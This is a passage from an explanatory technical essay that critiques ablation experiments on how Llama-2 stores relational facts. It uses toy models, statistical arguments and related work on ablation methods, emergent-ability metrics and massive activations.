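| company_hq | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| person_plays_instrument | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 103 | 25 | 78 |

The model failed on only 25 of the 103 facts. The other 78 survived the loss of either group but not of both. This is good evidence that most of these facts, at least, don't each have their own neurons. Double counting of gate and up outputs can't explain the result, because zeroing the extra 2,000 alone silences every hidden unit that the step from 1,000 to 3,000 newly silenced.

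This could happen in at least two ways. The groups could be redundant, so that either is enough to produce the answer. Or both could add to the right answer's score, and the model goes wrong only when the total falls too far. Suppose that "Detroit" leads the next-best city by 3 points, and that removing the top 1,000 neurons lowers the lead by 2 points and removing the next 2,000 lowers it by 1.5. The model still answers correctly after losing either group, but losing both puts "Detroit" half a point behind, and the model names another city. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it records only whether the answer was right. Recording the probability of the right answer would help. If the groups were redundant, removing one of them should barely change that probability, whereas in the Detroit example it should fall noticeably each time.

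Most single relations have too few facts to support firm conclusions. None of the five company_hq facts failed when only the extra 2,000 lower-ranked neurons were removed, but this is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The difference between star_constellation, where none of 14 facts failed, and person_sport_position, where 11 of 20 did, is much too large to be due to chance. The ranking may place some of the most important neurons for person_sport_position too low, or some of these facts may depend on neurons of their own. This relation and person_mother account for 16 of the 25 failures, while only 9 of 76 facts failed in the other ten relations.

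The experiment lacks an important control, in which the top 1,000 neurons are zeroed together with 2,000 random ones. Without it, we can't tell whether the neurons ranked from 1,001 to 3,000 contribute anything particular to the relation, because losing the top 1,000 may leave many answers with such a small lead that almost any further damage would make them wrong. The earlier random baseline doesn't settle this, because it started from an intact model in which every answer had its full lead. Random damage that lowers an answer's lead by 0.5 points would reverse a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 3. If the model lost about as many facts with the random neurons as it did with the ranked ones, the extra 2,000 would have no special role. Losing only a few would be much stronger evidence that the ranked neurons belong to the relation. The control would take little computing time, since there are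 only 600 held-out questions.

The second half of the newer definition, that no single neuron fully encodes a fact, is plausible, but the February experiments don't test it directly. The smallest group in the February curves has ten neurons, and the additional experiment compares groups of thousands. For the 78 facts that survived the loss of either group, no neuron in the top 3,000 can be indispensable, unless the damage from losing one neuron cancels the damage from losing another. Those facts could still depend on a single neuron elsewhere in the model, and some of the other facts might well depend on one neuron.

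### Frequent facts and rare facts

As neurons are removed, the model loses some facts of a relation sooner than others, even if they all draw on many of the same neurons. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model keeps a fact longer if it appeared more often in the training data. Meta hasn't released Llama-2's training data, so the researchers used Dolma, an open text collection of three trillion tokens, as a stand-in. For each fact, they counted the documents that contain both the subject and the object.

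The researchers then compared resilient and sensitive facts within each relation. The model answered resilient facts correctly both before and after 3,000 neurons were zeroed, and sensitive facts correctly only before. The researchers made this comparison only at 3,000 neurons because zeroing fewer changed too few answers, and zeroing more made the model much worse on other relations too.

The resilient facts were more frequent on average in 9 of the 12 relations in the 7B model and in 9 of 11 in the 13B model, where landmark_country had no resilient facts to compare. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses both the direction and the relative size of the differences, gave p-values of 0.11 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 13B model. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level only in the 13B model, and it would narrowly miss a 2.5% threshold corrected for running two tests.

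The evidence may be a bit weaker than those p-values suggest. Liu and colleagues divide each difference by the average frequency of the sensitive facts. The result has a size of 9 when the resilient facts are ten times as frequent, but only 0.9 when the sensitive facts are. If they ran the test on these fractions, it gave too much weight to relations that fit the hypothesis. A cruder test that only counts how many relations differ in each direction gives p-values of about 0.15 and 0.07. A few very famous people or companies can also easily dominate an average, and would affect medians less.

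Frequency might matter in the way the example of Detroit's lead suggests. A fact that appeared many times in training may start with a larger lead over the alternatives, so it takes more damage to reverse that lead. Alternatively, a damaged model that can no longer retrieve a company's location may fall back on common answers, such as large cities, and still be right about companies based there. Those facts would also tend to have high document counts, because the name of a large city appears in so many documents. Comparing only facts with the same answer, such as companies based in one city, would remove this problem, but so few answers change at 3,000 neurons that the comparison would probably need a much larger dataset.

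## What can the shape of an ablation curve show?

An ablation curve tests very few of the possible sets of neurons. Liu and colleagues zeroed nine sets for each relation, from the top 10 neurons to the top 50,000, and each set contained all the smaller ones. There are about $10^{100}$ ways to choose 20 neurons from the 835,584 in the 7B model. Zeroing one of those sets might destroy the model's knowledge of company_hq and spare everything else, but experimenters would never test that set by itself if their ranking scattered its 20 neurons among thousands of others.

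### A bound in one direction

Let $A(S)$ be the accuracy on a relation after an experimenter ablates the set of neurons $S$, and let

$$m(k)=\min_{|S|\le k}A(S)$$

be the lowest accuracy that anyone could cause by ablating at most $k$ neurons. The top $k$ neurons of a ranking, $T_k$, are one of the sets that this minimum covers, so

$$A(T_k)\ge m(k).$$

Whether a relation depends on a few neurons is a question about $m(k)$, but the curve shows only $A(T_k)$, which may be far higher. Because $m(k)$ can be anywhere from zero to $A(T_k)$, a low $A(T_k)$ at a small $k$ guarantees that $m(k)$ is also low, even if the ranking is poor, but a high $A(T_k)$ doesn't show that $m(k)$ is high.

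For star_constellation, zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80% to 50%, so $m(50)$ is at most 50% on the questions tested. For person_occupation, accuracy was still about 20% after zeroing 50,000 neurons, but zeroing a set of thirty badly ranked neurons might have lowered it just as much.

A relation is localised only if the damage is also selective, and the same argument applies to selectivity. The most selective set of at most $k$ neurons is at least as selective as the top $k$. An early and selective fall therefore proves that a small decisive set exists, but a slow or unselective fall doesn't prove that there is none. The proof needs fresh questions, because someone who tries many sets on the same 50 questions may by chance find one whose ablation makes the model fail on them. It also shows only which neurons damage the relation when ablated, and the model may store the relation elsewhere.

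The curve would equal the bound if each neuron contributed a fixed amount to accuracy, regardless of which others were removed, and the ranking sorted neurons by that amount. Any gap between the curve and the bound comes from mistakes in the ranking or from interactions between neurons.

### Four toy models

Nobody knows $m(k)$ for a real language model, but we can easily work it out for invented ones. Each model below stores 100 facts about one relation and starts at 100% accuracy.

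Suppose each of 100 facts depends on one neuron that no other fact uses, and the ranking spreads these neurons evenly over its first 3,000 places. Accuracy then falls by one point for every 30 neurons removed. The average curve is almost a straight line, even though the model answers each fact correctly until its neuron is removed and never afterwards.

Suppose instead that the relation depends on 20 decisive neurons, each worth five points of accuracy, and that a noisy ranking places one of them in each successive group of 150 among its top 3,000. Accuracy falls by five points each time a decisive neuron is ablated and again reaches zero at 3,000. At the ablation sizes Liu and colleagues tested, the two curves look nearly the same.

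| Neurons removed | Accuracy with 100 private neurons | Accuracy with 20 decisive neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 99% | 100% |
| 200 | 94% | 95% |
| 500 | 84% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0% |

A 50-question test couldn't reliably distinguish these curves. But someone who knew which 20 neurons to remove could cut accuracy to zero in the model with decisive neurons, but only to 80% in the model with private ones.

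In a third model, 10,000 neurons each add 0.001 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the best wrong answer always scores 2. The ranking lists these 10,000 neurons first. After $k$ of them are removed, the right answer leads by $8-0.001k$. The accuracy curve therefore stays at 100% while $k$ is below 8,000 and drops straight to 0% once $k$ is above it, even though all 10,000 neurons contribute equally.

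That cliff depends on every question having an equally strong wrong answer. If the scores of the best wrong answers were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the model would lose a share $k/10{,}000$ of the facts after $k$ removals, and the curve would be a straight line. So the same 10,000 equal contributors can produce either a cliff or a straight line.

In a final case, the same 20 decisive neurons rank at the top, but each has a backup neuron that can do its job. Removing the top 20 therefore doesn't change accuracy. If the backups rank 7,981 to 8,000, accuracy stays at 100% for almost 8,000 removals and then collapses, much as it does with 10,000 equal contributors.

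| What the relation depends on | Curve | Lowest accuracy possible after 40 removals, $m(40)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 private neurons | Steady fall to zero at 3,000 | 60% |
| 20 decisive neurons | Steady fall to zero at 3,000 | 0% |
| 10,000 equal contributors | Flat, then a collapse at 8,000 | 100% |
| 20 decisive neurons with twins | Flat, then a collapse at 8,000 | 0% |

The evidence for whether a relation is localised or distributed is how many neurons have been removed by the time accuracy is low, not how steeply accuracy fell. If accuracy declined gradually but reached zero after 40 neurons were removed, with other relations intact, that would show the relation is localised. A sudden collapse at 8,000 neurons shows only that removing some set of 8,000 is enough to destroy the relation. If removing a group of neurons has no effect, that doesn't show that they do nothing.

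Evidence that a relation is distributed has to come from elsewhere. One option is to remove each of the top 3,000 neurons on the toss of a coin, measure the loss, and repeat this many times. If the whole group is worth $L$ points, split equally among $N$ neurons whose effects add up, the loss varies between draws with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{L}{2\sqrt N}.$$

With $L=100$, that is about 11 points for 20 decisive neurons, 5 for 100 private ones, and 0.9 if all 3,000 contribute equally. Very consistent losses would therefore suggest that many neurons contribute. This reasoning fails when neurons have twins, because the effect of removing both twins is not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

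### How scoring can create a cliff

If 10,000 neurons contribute equally to the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, removing the first one already shrinks the lead, but accuracy stays at 100% until the lead is gone. A continuous measure would show the damage earlier, though some continuous measures are better than others. If the lead is a difference in logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities) and all other answers have negligible probability, the right answer's probability is $1/(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$.

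| Neurons removed | Lead | Probability of the right answer | Its logarithm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 100% |
| 7,000 | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 | 100% |
| 9,000 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 | 0% |
| 10,000 | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0% |

The probability and its logarithm barely change over the first 4,000 removals, although the lead falls by half. The lead is therefore the more useful measure. It also distinguishes this model from the one with twins, where the lead would keep its full value until removal of the twins began.

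*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) studies the same distortion in "emergent abilities", tasks at which small models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts as correct only when all $L$ tokens are right, the expected accuracy is roughly $p^L$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases accuracy from 50% to 90% on one-token answers, but from 3% to 59% on five-token answers.

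They tested this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

Liu and colleagues compare only two tokens, so answer length affects their curves only mildly. If $p$ fell from 0.9 to 0.7, accuracy would fall from 81% to 49%. The bigger distortion probably comes from counting an answer as right however small its lead. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that a small test set hides low scores. With 50 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 1% will score zero about 60% of the time, so a curve that reaches zero may not mean the model has lost everything.

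However, scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain threshold, and this was still true when two continuous scores replaced accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. A review of this debate in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some of the reported jumps but not all.

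All of this work concerns training and model size, not ablation, but it suggests checking any cliff in accuracy against a continuous score such as the lead. If the cliff disappears when the experimenter plots the lead, it came from the threshold. If the lead also drops suddenly, the model has probably just lost something it was relying on, such as its last backup.

### Axes and averages

Liu and colleagues tested sizes spaced very roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of neurons instead of adding to it. The choice of scale can change a curve's apparent shape completely. Suppose accuracy falls by one point for every 500 neurons ablated and reaches zero at 50,000. On an ordinary axis, this is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis from 10 to 50,000, accuracy is still 98% more than halfway across, and it loses its last 60 points in roughly the final tenth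 of the plot.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a straight decline on that logarithmic axis for an even loss. Such a line would mean that removing about the first 700 neurons, 1.4% of the total, caused half the damage. Liu and colleagues also took no measurement between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons, so a sudden drop at 8,000 would appear as a slope between those two points.

Averaging over facts causes a separate problem, familiar to psychologists from learning curves. William Estes warned in 1956 that a group's average curve could come from infinitely many combinations of individual curves. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves for neuroscientists, traces the concern back to the 1930s. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrate it with a simulation of 50 learners. Each learner jumps from guessing to near-perfect accuracy in a single step,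 but they jump at different times, so the average rises smoothly.

To fix this, they line up the individual curves at the point where each learner first reaches a set standard, and then average them. In data from people learning to sort images by a rule, the realigned curves jumped by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

One could do the same with facts by lining up their curves at the neuron count where the model first gets each one wrong, but the curves would have to plot the lead. With right-or-wrong scoring, every curve would show a sudden loss, because a single fact can only go from right to wrong. If each fact depended on 100 private neurons, its lead would drop all at once, while with 10,000 equal contributors it would shrink steadily towards zero.

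Smith and Ell note that lining up curves at the point where each meets a standard can exaggerate the jump, because scores just before that point are low by definition. Their simulations suggest that this hardly affected their own result, but it could matter for a fact whose lead fluctuates around zero.

### The same kind of decline, read in two ways

Researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from steady declines. Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, wanted to measure what share of a model's neurons takes part in a task. They scored each neuron by how much it pushed the model towards the tokens of its own answer, and kept the top 0.1% in each layer. To check this choice, they masked neurons selected on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Performance fell steadily as they masked more neurons, and much more sharply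 than when they masked random ones. They took this as confirmation that their selection was valid. (Their text attributes the plotted result to GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model, but the caption names Llama-3-8B, which has no experts.)

The comparison with random neurons shows that some of the selected neurons matter, but not that most of them do. In the toy model with 20 decisive neurons, the curve also falls steadily and far faster than a random one would, although 2,980 of the 3,000 selected neurons contribute nothing. Another result from Ying and colleagues is more informative. Masking the GSM8K neurons had little effect on ARC, so the harm to GSM8K can't have come only from neurons that the model needs for everything. But masking the ARC neurons harmed both tasks, which the researchers attribute to the wider range of abilities that ARC requires.

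Liu and colleagues found that zeroing more neurons removed more facts, and concluded from this gradual loss that relational knowledge is spread across neurons in a way that can vary a lot from fact to fact.

Liu and colleagues reasoned in a similar way about neurons for concepts, which they ranked by the same method. Ablating 3,000 of these neurons sharply reduced accuracy on facts about superheroes and stars, but in the 13B model, accuracy on facts about people stayed stable. They assume that knowledge about people is spread over a much larger population of neurons, so 3,000 may be too few to affect it. That may be right, but the same result would follow if the ranking had missed the important neurons or if other neurons had compensated for their loss.

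Their experiment with the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000 is better evidence against private neurons, but its results would fit a few decisive neurons with duplicates about as well as thousands of neurons that each contribute a little.

### Searching for a decisive set

A better way to study $m(k)$ is to search directly for small, damaging sets. If the neurons' effects are additive, a simple search by halving can work. In the toy model with 20 decisive neurons, the experimenter removes the top 3,000 and then restores them in blocks of 150. Restoring each block recovers five points. Restoring half of a block shows which half contains the neuron responsible, and about eight halvings identify it. Finding all 20 would take around 160 further runs of the test, far fewer than $10^{100}$. The method fails when neurons interact, so those cases need a search that can adjust a whole set at once.

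Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) built a search of this kind in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They used four sizes of GPT-2, an older family of models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They targeted ten small groups of related facts, such as (house, IsA, building), each containing 11 to 40 facts. Seven groups came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and three from ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense facts.

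The search gives each weight in the upper half of the model's layers an adjustable number $l_i$. A sigmoid function turns this number, with some random noise added during training, into a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off at 0.5 decides whether the weight belongs to the set to be removed. The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the $l_i$, treating the cut-off as if it were smooth, to reduce a weighted sum of four penalties:

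$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{suppress}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{other facts}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}+\lambda_4 L_{\text{size}}.$$

The search minimizes four penalties together. The first is low when the damaged model's predictions for the target facts are spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. The next two are low when its predictions for other facts and for ordinary Wikipedia text stay close to those of the intact model. The last is low when the removed set is small.

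Bayazit and colleagues also ran a version that removes whole neurons by masking all the weights connected to a neuron together. They compared both versions with random removals of the same size. These are the average changes in perplexity for the smallest GPT-2 on the WordNet groups, where a bigger rise means worse predictions.

| What they removed | Share of the upper layers | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
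|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting perplexity) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Weights found by the search | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons found by the search | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The search over weights found sets whose removal badly damaged recall of the target facts and left the rest almost untouched, which is the kind of evidence the one-sided bound allows. The effect held when Bayazit and colleagues rephrased the facts in 20 other ways. It also held when they slightly enlarged the removed set, so it didn't depend on one exact choice of weights.

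Removing the whole neurons that the search found did plenty of damage, but the damage wasn't selective. It harmed other WordNet facts more than removing random neurons did, and other ConceptNet facts about as much. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that each neuron has too many roles for a set of whole neurons to separate them. This is some evidence against small, selective sets of neurons in GPT-2, but a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better search might still find such a set.

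The successful sets are a small share of the model but still contain many weights. The search covered about 42 million weights in the upper half of the smallest GPT-2, so 1.4% is roughly 600,000 weights for a group that averages 14 facts. Smaller sets may exist, since the search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest. When Bayazit and colleagues dropped the penalty for harming other facts, the search removed only 0.2% of the weights. This raised perplexity by about 21,000 on the target facts, but also by about 1,700 on other facts. Much of the larger set may therefore be needed only to limit the harm to other facts.

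They also repeated the search for the same facts with different random seeds. The resulting sets of weights had a Jaccard similarity of only 3–4%, which means that two sets shared about 6–8% of their weights. Random sets of this size would have a similarity of about 0.7%. Removing the weights common to three such sets raised perplexity on the target facts by just 8. Removing all three sets together raised it by 1,984, compared with an average of 379 for one set alone, though it also did more harm to other facts.

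So the same facts have many different decisive sets, and each one comes close to meeting the definition of localised. Finding one of them doesn't show that the knowledge is held only there. Losing any one set does serious damage, whereas with redundancy the model would cope with the loss of either set. A computation with several essential steps would behave like this, because disrupting any one step would spoil the answer.

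The WordNet results concern groups of facts rather than a relation, because the target and control facts all shared a single relation. A successful search removed the model's knowledge of one topic and kept the relation working. A search for a set tied to company_hq would use headquarters facts as the target and facts from other relations as controls, including other facts about the same companies. Removing that set should also damage headquarters facts about companies the search never used. Bayazit and colleagues measured suppression on the same facts they used in the search, so their sets might work by disrupting each fact separately.

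Such a search looks feasible for Llama-2-7B. A mask over its 352,256 hidden units would have far fewer adjustable numbers than the 42 million in the smallest GPT-2, although each step would have to run a much larger model. A failed search would be more convincing if the same method could recover a decisive set that someone had planted in a model.

### Keeping neurons instead of removing them

Removing neurons tests which ones the model needs. A keep-only curve tests which ones are enough. The experimenter starts with a large group of neurons ablated, restores the top $k$, and measures accuracy as $k$ grows. If $B(S)$ is the accuracy when only the set $S$ from that group is active, then

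$$B(T_k)\le\max_{|S|\le k}B(S),$$

so the earlier bound reappears in reverse. A quick recovery proves that a small sufficient set exists, but a slow one doesn't prove that none does. The two kinds of test can give very different numbers, even for the toy models with a perfect ranking.

| What the relation depends on | Fewest removals that bring accuracy to zero | Fewest neurons that keep it at 100% |
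|---|---|---|
| 100 private neurons | 100 | 100 |
| 20 decisive neurons | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 equal contributors | About 8,000 | About 2,000 |
| 20 decisive neurons with twins | 40 | 20 |

With 10,000 equal contributors, the right answer needs a score of just over 2 to win, and about 2,000 neurons can supply that. With twins, keeping only the top 20 neurons preserves every answer, even though removing them also loses none. A keep-only curve can therefore reveal neurons that a removal curve misses because of redundancy. The opposite can also happen. The three critical neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* were necessary for almost everything the model did, but three neurons are unlikely to be enough for company_hq.

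The hard part is choosing which neurons to ablate at the start. If the experimenter switches off all the other neurons, the model will produce gibberish, and the curve will mostly measure how many neurons the model needs to write at all. A narrower test switches off only a relation's highest-ranked neurons and leaves the rest of the model running. In a small version of this test, Liu and colleagues restored the top 1,000 neurons and kept the next 2,000 at zero, which brought back most of the answers they tested.

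A full keep-only curve would restore 10, 50, 200 neurons and so on from the same starting point, while tracking other relations. Starting from 3,000 ablated neurons would make sense for many relations in the 7B model, because other relations mostly still work with that many ablated. Starting from 50,000 would be a poor choice for company_hq, because the model then fails on every relation, and a recovery might only mean that it could produce sensible answers again.

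## Does ablation damage mean that the relation was stored there?

When an experimenter zeroes a neuron, accuracy on company_hq may fall for any of three reasons. The neuron may have carried information about the relation, such as a signal that the answer should be a city. It may have carried something that the model needs for every answer. Or its information may hardly have mattered, but later layers rarely receive a zero from it and work less well when they do. Only the first reason would suggest that the relation is stored in that neuron, and even then the neuron might just pass on a signal that earlier layers computed.

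### What to put in a neuron's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement value "spoofing". A replacement value can make the model treat one prompt as if it were another. It can also conflict with the outputs of the intact components, producing a combination of values that never occurred in training.

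Zero ablation replaces the neuron's value with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the value from another prompt, drawn at random. Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least harm on average:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(X;a),\,M(X)\bigr).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $X$, $M(X;a)$ is its output with the neuron's value fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. There is no simple formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

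Suppose that a neuron has the value 17 on company_hq prompts, 11 on star_constellation prompts, and 10 on both person_father and person_mother prompts, and that the four relations are equally common. Suppose also that replacing the neuron's value reduces the right answer's lead by one point for every unit of difference between the replacement and the real value.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Points lost on company_hq | Average lost on the other three | Average over all four |
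|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 17 | 10.3 | 12 |
| Resample | 10, 10, 11 or 17 at random | 5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Mean | 12 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Optimal | 10 | 7 | 0.3 | 2 |

All four methods remove all the information that the neuron's value carried about the prompt. The missing information can therefore account for at most 2 points of loss, the lowest average among the methods. The other 10 points lost under zero ablation come from using zero as the replacement value. Zero ablation also makes the neuron look important for fathers and constellations, although nearly all of the unavoidable loss is on company_hq.

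Li and Janson prove that no ablation method that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than optimal ablation. Resampling, for instance, amounts to trying many constants, and the average of their losses can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

The choice of prompts used to compute the replacement value matters as much as the choice of method. If the experimenter used only company_hq prompts, the mean, resampled and optimal values would all be 17. Ablation would then do no damage, and the neuron would look irrelevant even though it distinguishes this relation from the others perfectly. Li and Janson take their values from the prompts of the task under study. That suits their main example, where the information that matters changes from prompt to prompt, but a test of a relation needs values from a mixture of relations.

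They tested GPT-2-small on a task where it must supply the right name to complete a sentence about two people, and ablated attention heads and whole feed-forward layers one at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage from zeroing did not come from deleting information.

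The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on a nearly identical prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

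But GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation in several model families. The two losses had a correlation of 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with the highest correlations, the units' average values were close to zero, so the two ablations were almost the same intervention. The high correlations don't prove that setting a unit to zero is harmless, because a unit that alternates between −5 and 5 also averages zero without ever taking that value.

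*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) made a similar comparison for circuits of neurons selected by two attribution methods. Accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.80 to 0.98, depending on attribution method and setting. Mean ablation made the circuits look somewhat more specific to their tasks. The paper's specificity gap was 36.1 points under mean ablation and 29.4 under zero ablation with one attribution method, and 30.7 and 26.8 with the other. The main exceptions were two Llama-3.2-3B models, whose circuits looked clearly less necessary under mean ablation with one of the methods.

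Liu and colleagues ablated neurons only by setting them to zero. Judging by the newer results, this probably doesn't explain most of the accuracy that Llama-2 lost when they ablated 3,000 neurons, but it may have made some of the damage look less selective than it would have with better replacement values.

### A fairer random control

Liu and colleagues also don't mention matching the random control neurons in these experiments to the ranked neurons by layer, matrix or size of activation. Ablating the ranked neurons may therefore do more damage for reasons unrelated to the relation.

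Later layers can make up for damage to earlier ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that models recovered from disturbances in early layers by using the layers that followed. When the researchers primed the models with another language, the neurons for grammar shifted towards the last layers, and ablating random units also did more harm. Ablating the same number of neurons can therefore do more or less harm depending on the layer, and the ranked neurons are mostly in the middle layers.

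The kind of output matters too. A random draw of 3,000 outputs from Llama-2-7B includes about 470 down outputs on average and silences roughly 2,525 hidden units. A ranked list of the same length could silence noticeably more or fewer, depending on its mix of outputs.

Activation size is probably the most important of the three. The ranking for company_hq favours neurons with higher values on headquarters prompts, so it may select more neurons that are active. Zeroing these would do more damage than zeroing inactive ones, even if they had no particular connection with headquarters.

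A matched control would pair each ranked neuron with a random unranked one from the same layer and matrix, with a similar activation size on company_hq prompts. The control set would also have as many gate and up outputs that share a hidden unit as the ranked set. Suppose ablating the ranked neurons cut accuracy from 60% to 30%. If ablating the matched neurons cut it only to 55%, most of the damage would depend on something the ranking captured beyond layer, matrix and activation size. If it cut accuracy to 35%, the ranking would have added little beyond those properties.

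Ablating random units can also lower performance considerably. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean-ablating the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* offers better evidence that the selected neurons have a special role, because its control took equal numbers of random neurons from each layer, though the paper doesn't mention matching them by activation size.

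Another option is to choose a control that does as much overall damage as ablating the ranked set. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, recommends controls that cause the same overall loss of language ability while removing different parameters. For company_hq, the experimenter would ablate random neurons until perplexity on ordinary text had risen as much as it does when the ranked set is ablated. This might take 12,000 random neurons instead of 3,000. If accuracy on company_hq stayed much higher after ablating the random neurons, general damage couldn't explain the effect of ablating the ranked ones.

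### When every relation fails

Matching works only if the model contains other neurons similar enough to serve as controls, and a few values in Llama-2 have no close match. These values may explain why zeroing the top 50,000 neurons for company_hq brought accuracy on every relation close to zero in the 7B model. Zeroing sets of the same size for other relations rarely did this, so the number of neurons alone can't explain the drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the company_hq neurons support the model's general ability to generate text.

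Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that this ability can depend on very few values. In the residual stream of Llama-2-7B, a typical value has a magnitude of about 0.2, but up to four values per text are far larger, with the largest reaching about 2,600. These massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Llama-2-13B has two massive activations, both at the first token.

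Sun and colleagues changed these values once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. The accuracies below are averages over five tasks.

| Massive activations | 7B: perplexity on Wikipedia text | 7B: accuracy | 13B: perplexity on Wikipedia text | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
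| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Neither did setting the massive activations to their means, so their exact values carry almost no information about the text. The model relies on these activations as constants. In later layers, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them, so removing them presumably disrupts attention for every kind of question.

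Massive activations appear in the residual stream, but feed-forward layers seem to create them. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them to the intermediate state of an early feed-forward layer, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also identifies a single layer as their origin. If that is right for Llama-2-7B, the outputs that Liu and colleagues count as neurons include the two numbers that layer 2 adds to the two critical coordinates. Zeroing those two could wreck the model. Even a single weight could be critical, because each down-projection output is a weighted sum of hidden units. If one hidden unit supplies most of that sum, zeroing its weight removes most of the massive activation.

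A random set of 50,000 neurons has about a 12% chance of containing at least one of two given neurons. Among twelve such sets, one for each relation, we would expect one or two to contain one. So if these two neurons were responsible for the general collapse, seeing it for a single relation is roughly what we would expect by chance, and the collapse need not be related to headquarters.

The ranked sets aren't random, and prompt length could affect which of them contain these neurons. The ranking uses each neuron's average over a prompt, so an output of about 2,557 at the first token and close to zero elsewhere averages 213 over 12 tokens but 160 over 16. A neuron with this output would therefore rank high for relations with short prompts. The other critical coordinate has a negative value, about −1,507, which averages −126 over 12 tokens and −94 over 16, so its neuron would rank high for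 relations with long prompts. Either neuron would look specific to a relation only because of how the template is worded.

This explanation is speculative, but an experimenter could easily test it by repeating the 50,000-neuron ablation with those two outputs restored and checking whether the other relations recover. Mean ablation would also help, but only with a separate mean for each position. If a value is large at only one or two tokens, its average over all the tokens of a long text is close to zero, so replacing the value with that average would do almost as much damage as setting it to zero.

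A model's general ability to produce language can also fail abruptly. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) masked neurons step by step in two models that process images as well as text. In both, the quality of the output first declined and then collapsed, after which further masking changed little. One model collapsed at step 5 and the other at step 1,200. Liu and colleagues didn't test any set of between 20,000 and 50,000 neurons, so we can't tell from their data whether the failure on company_hq was gradual or came from a few neurons near the end of the list. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text at each step would show when the model stops writing sensibly.

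### When the damage looks too small

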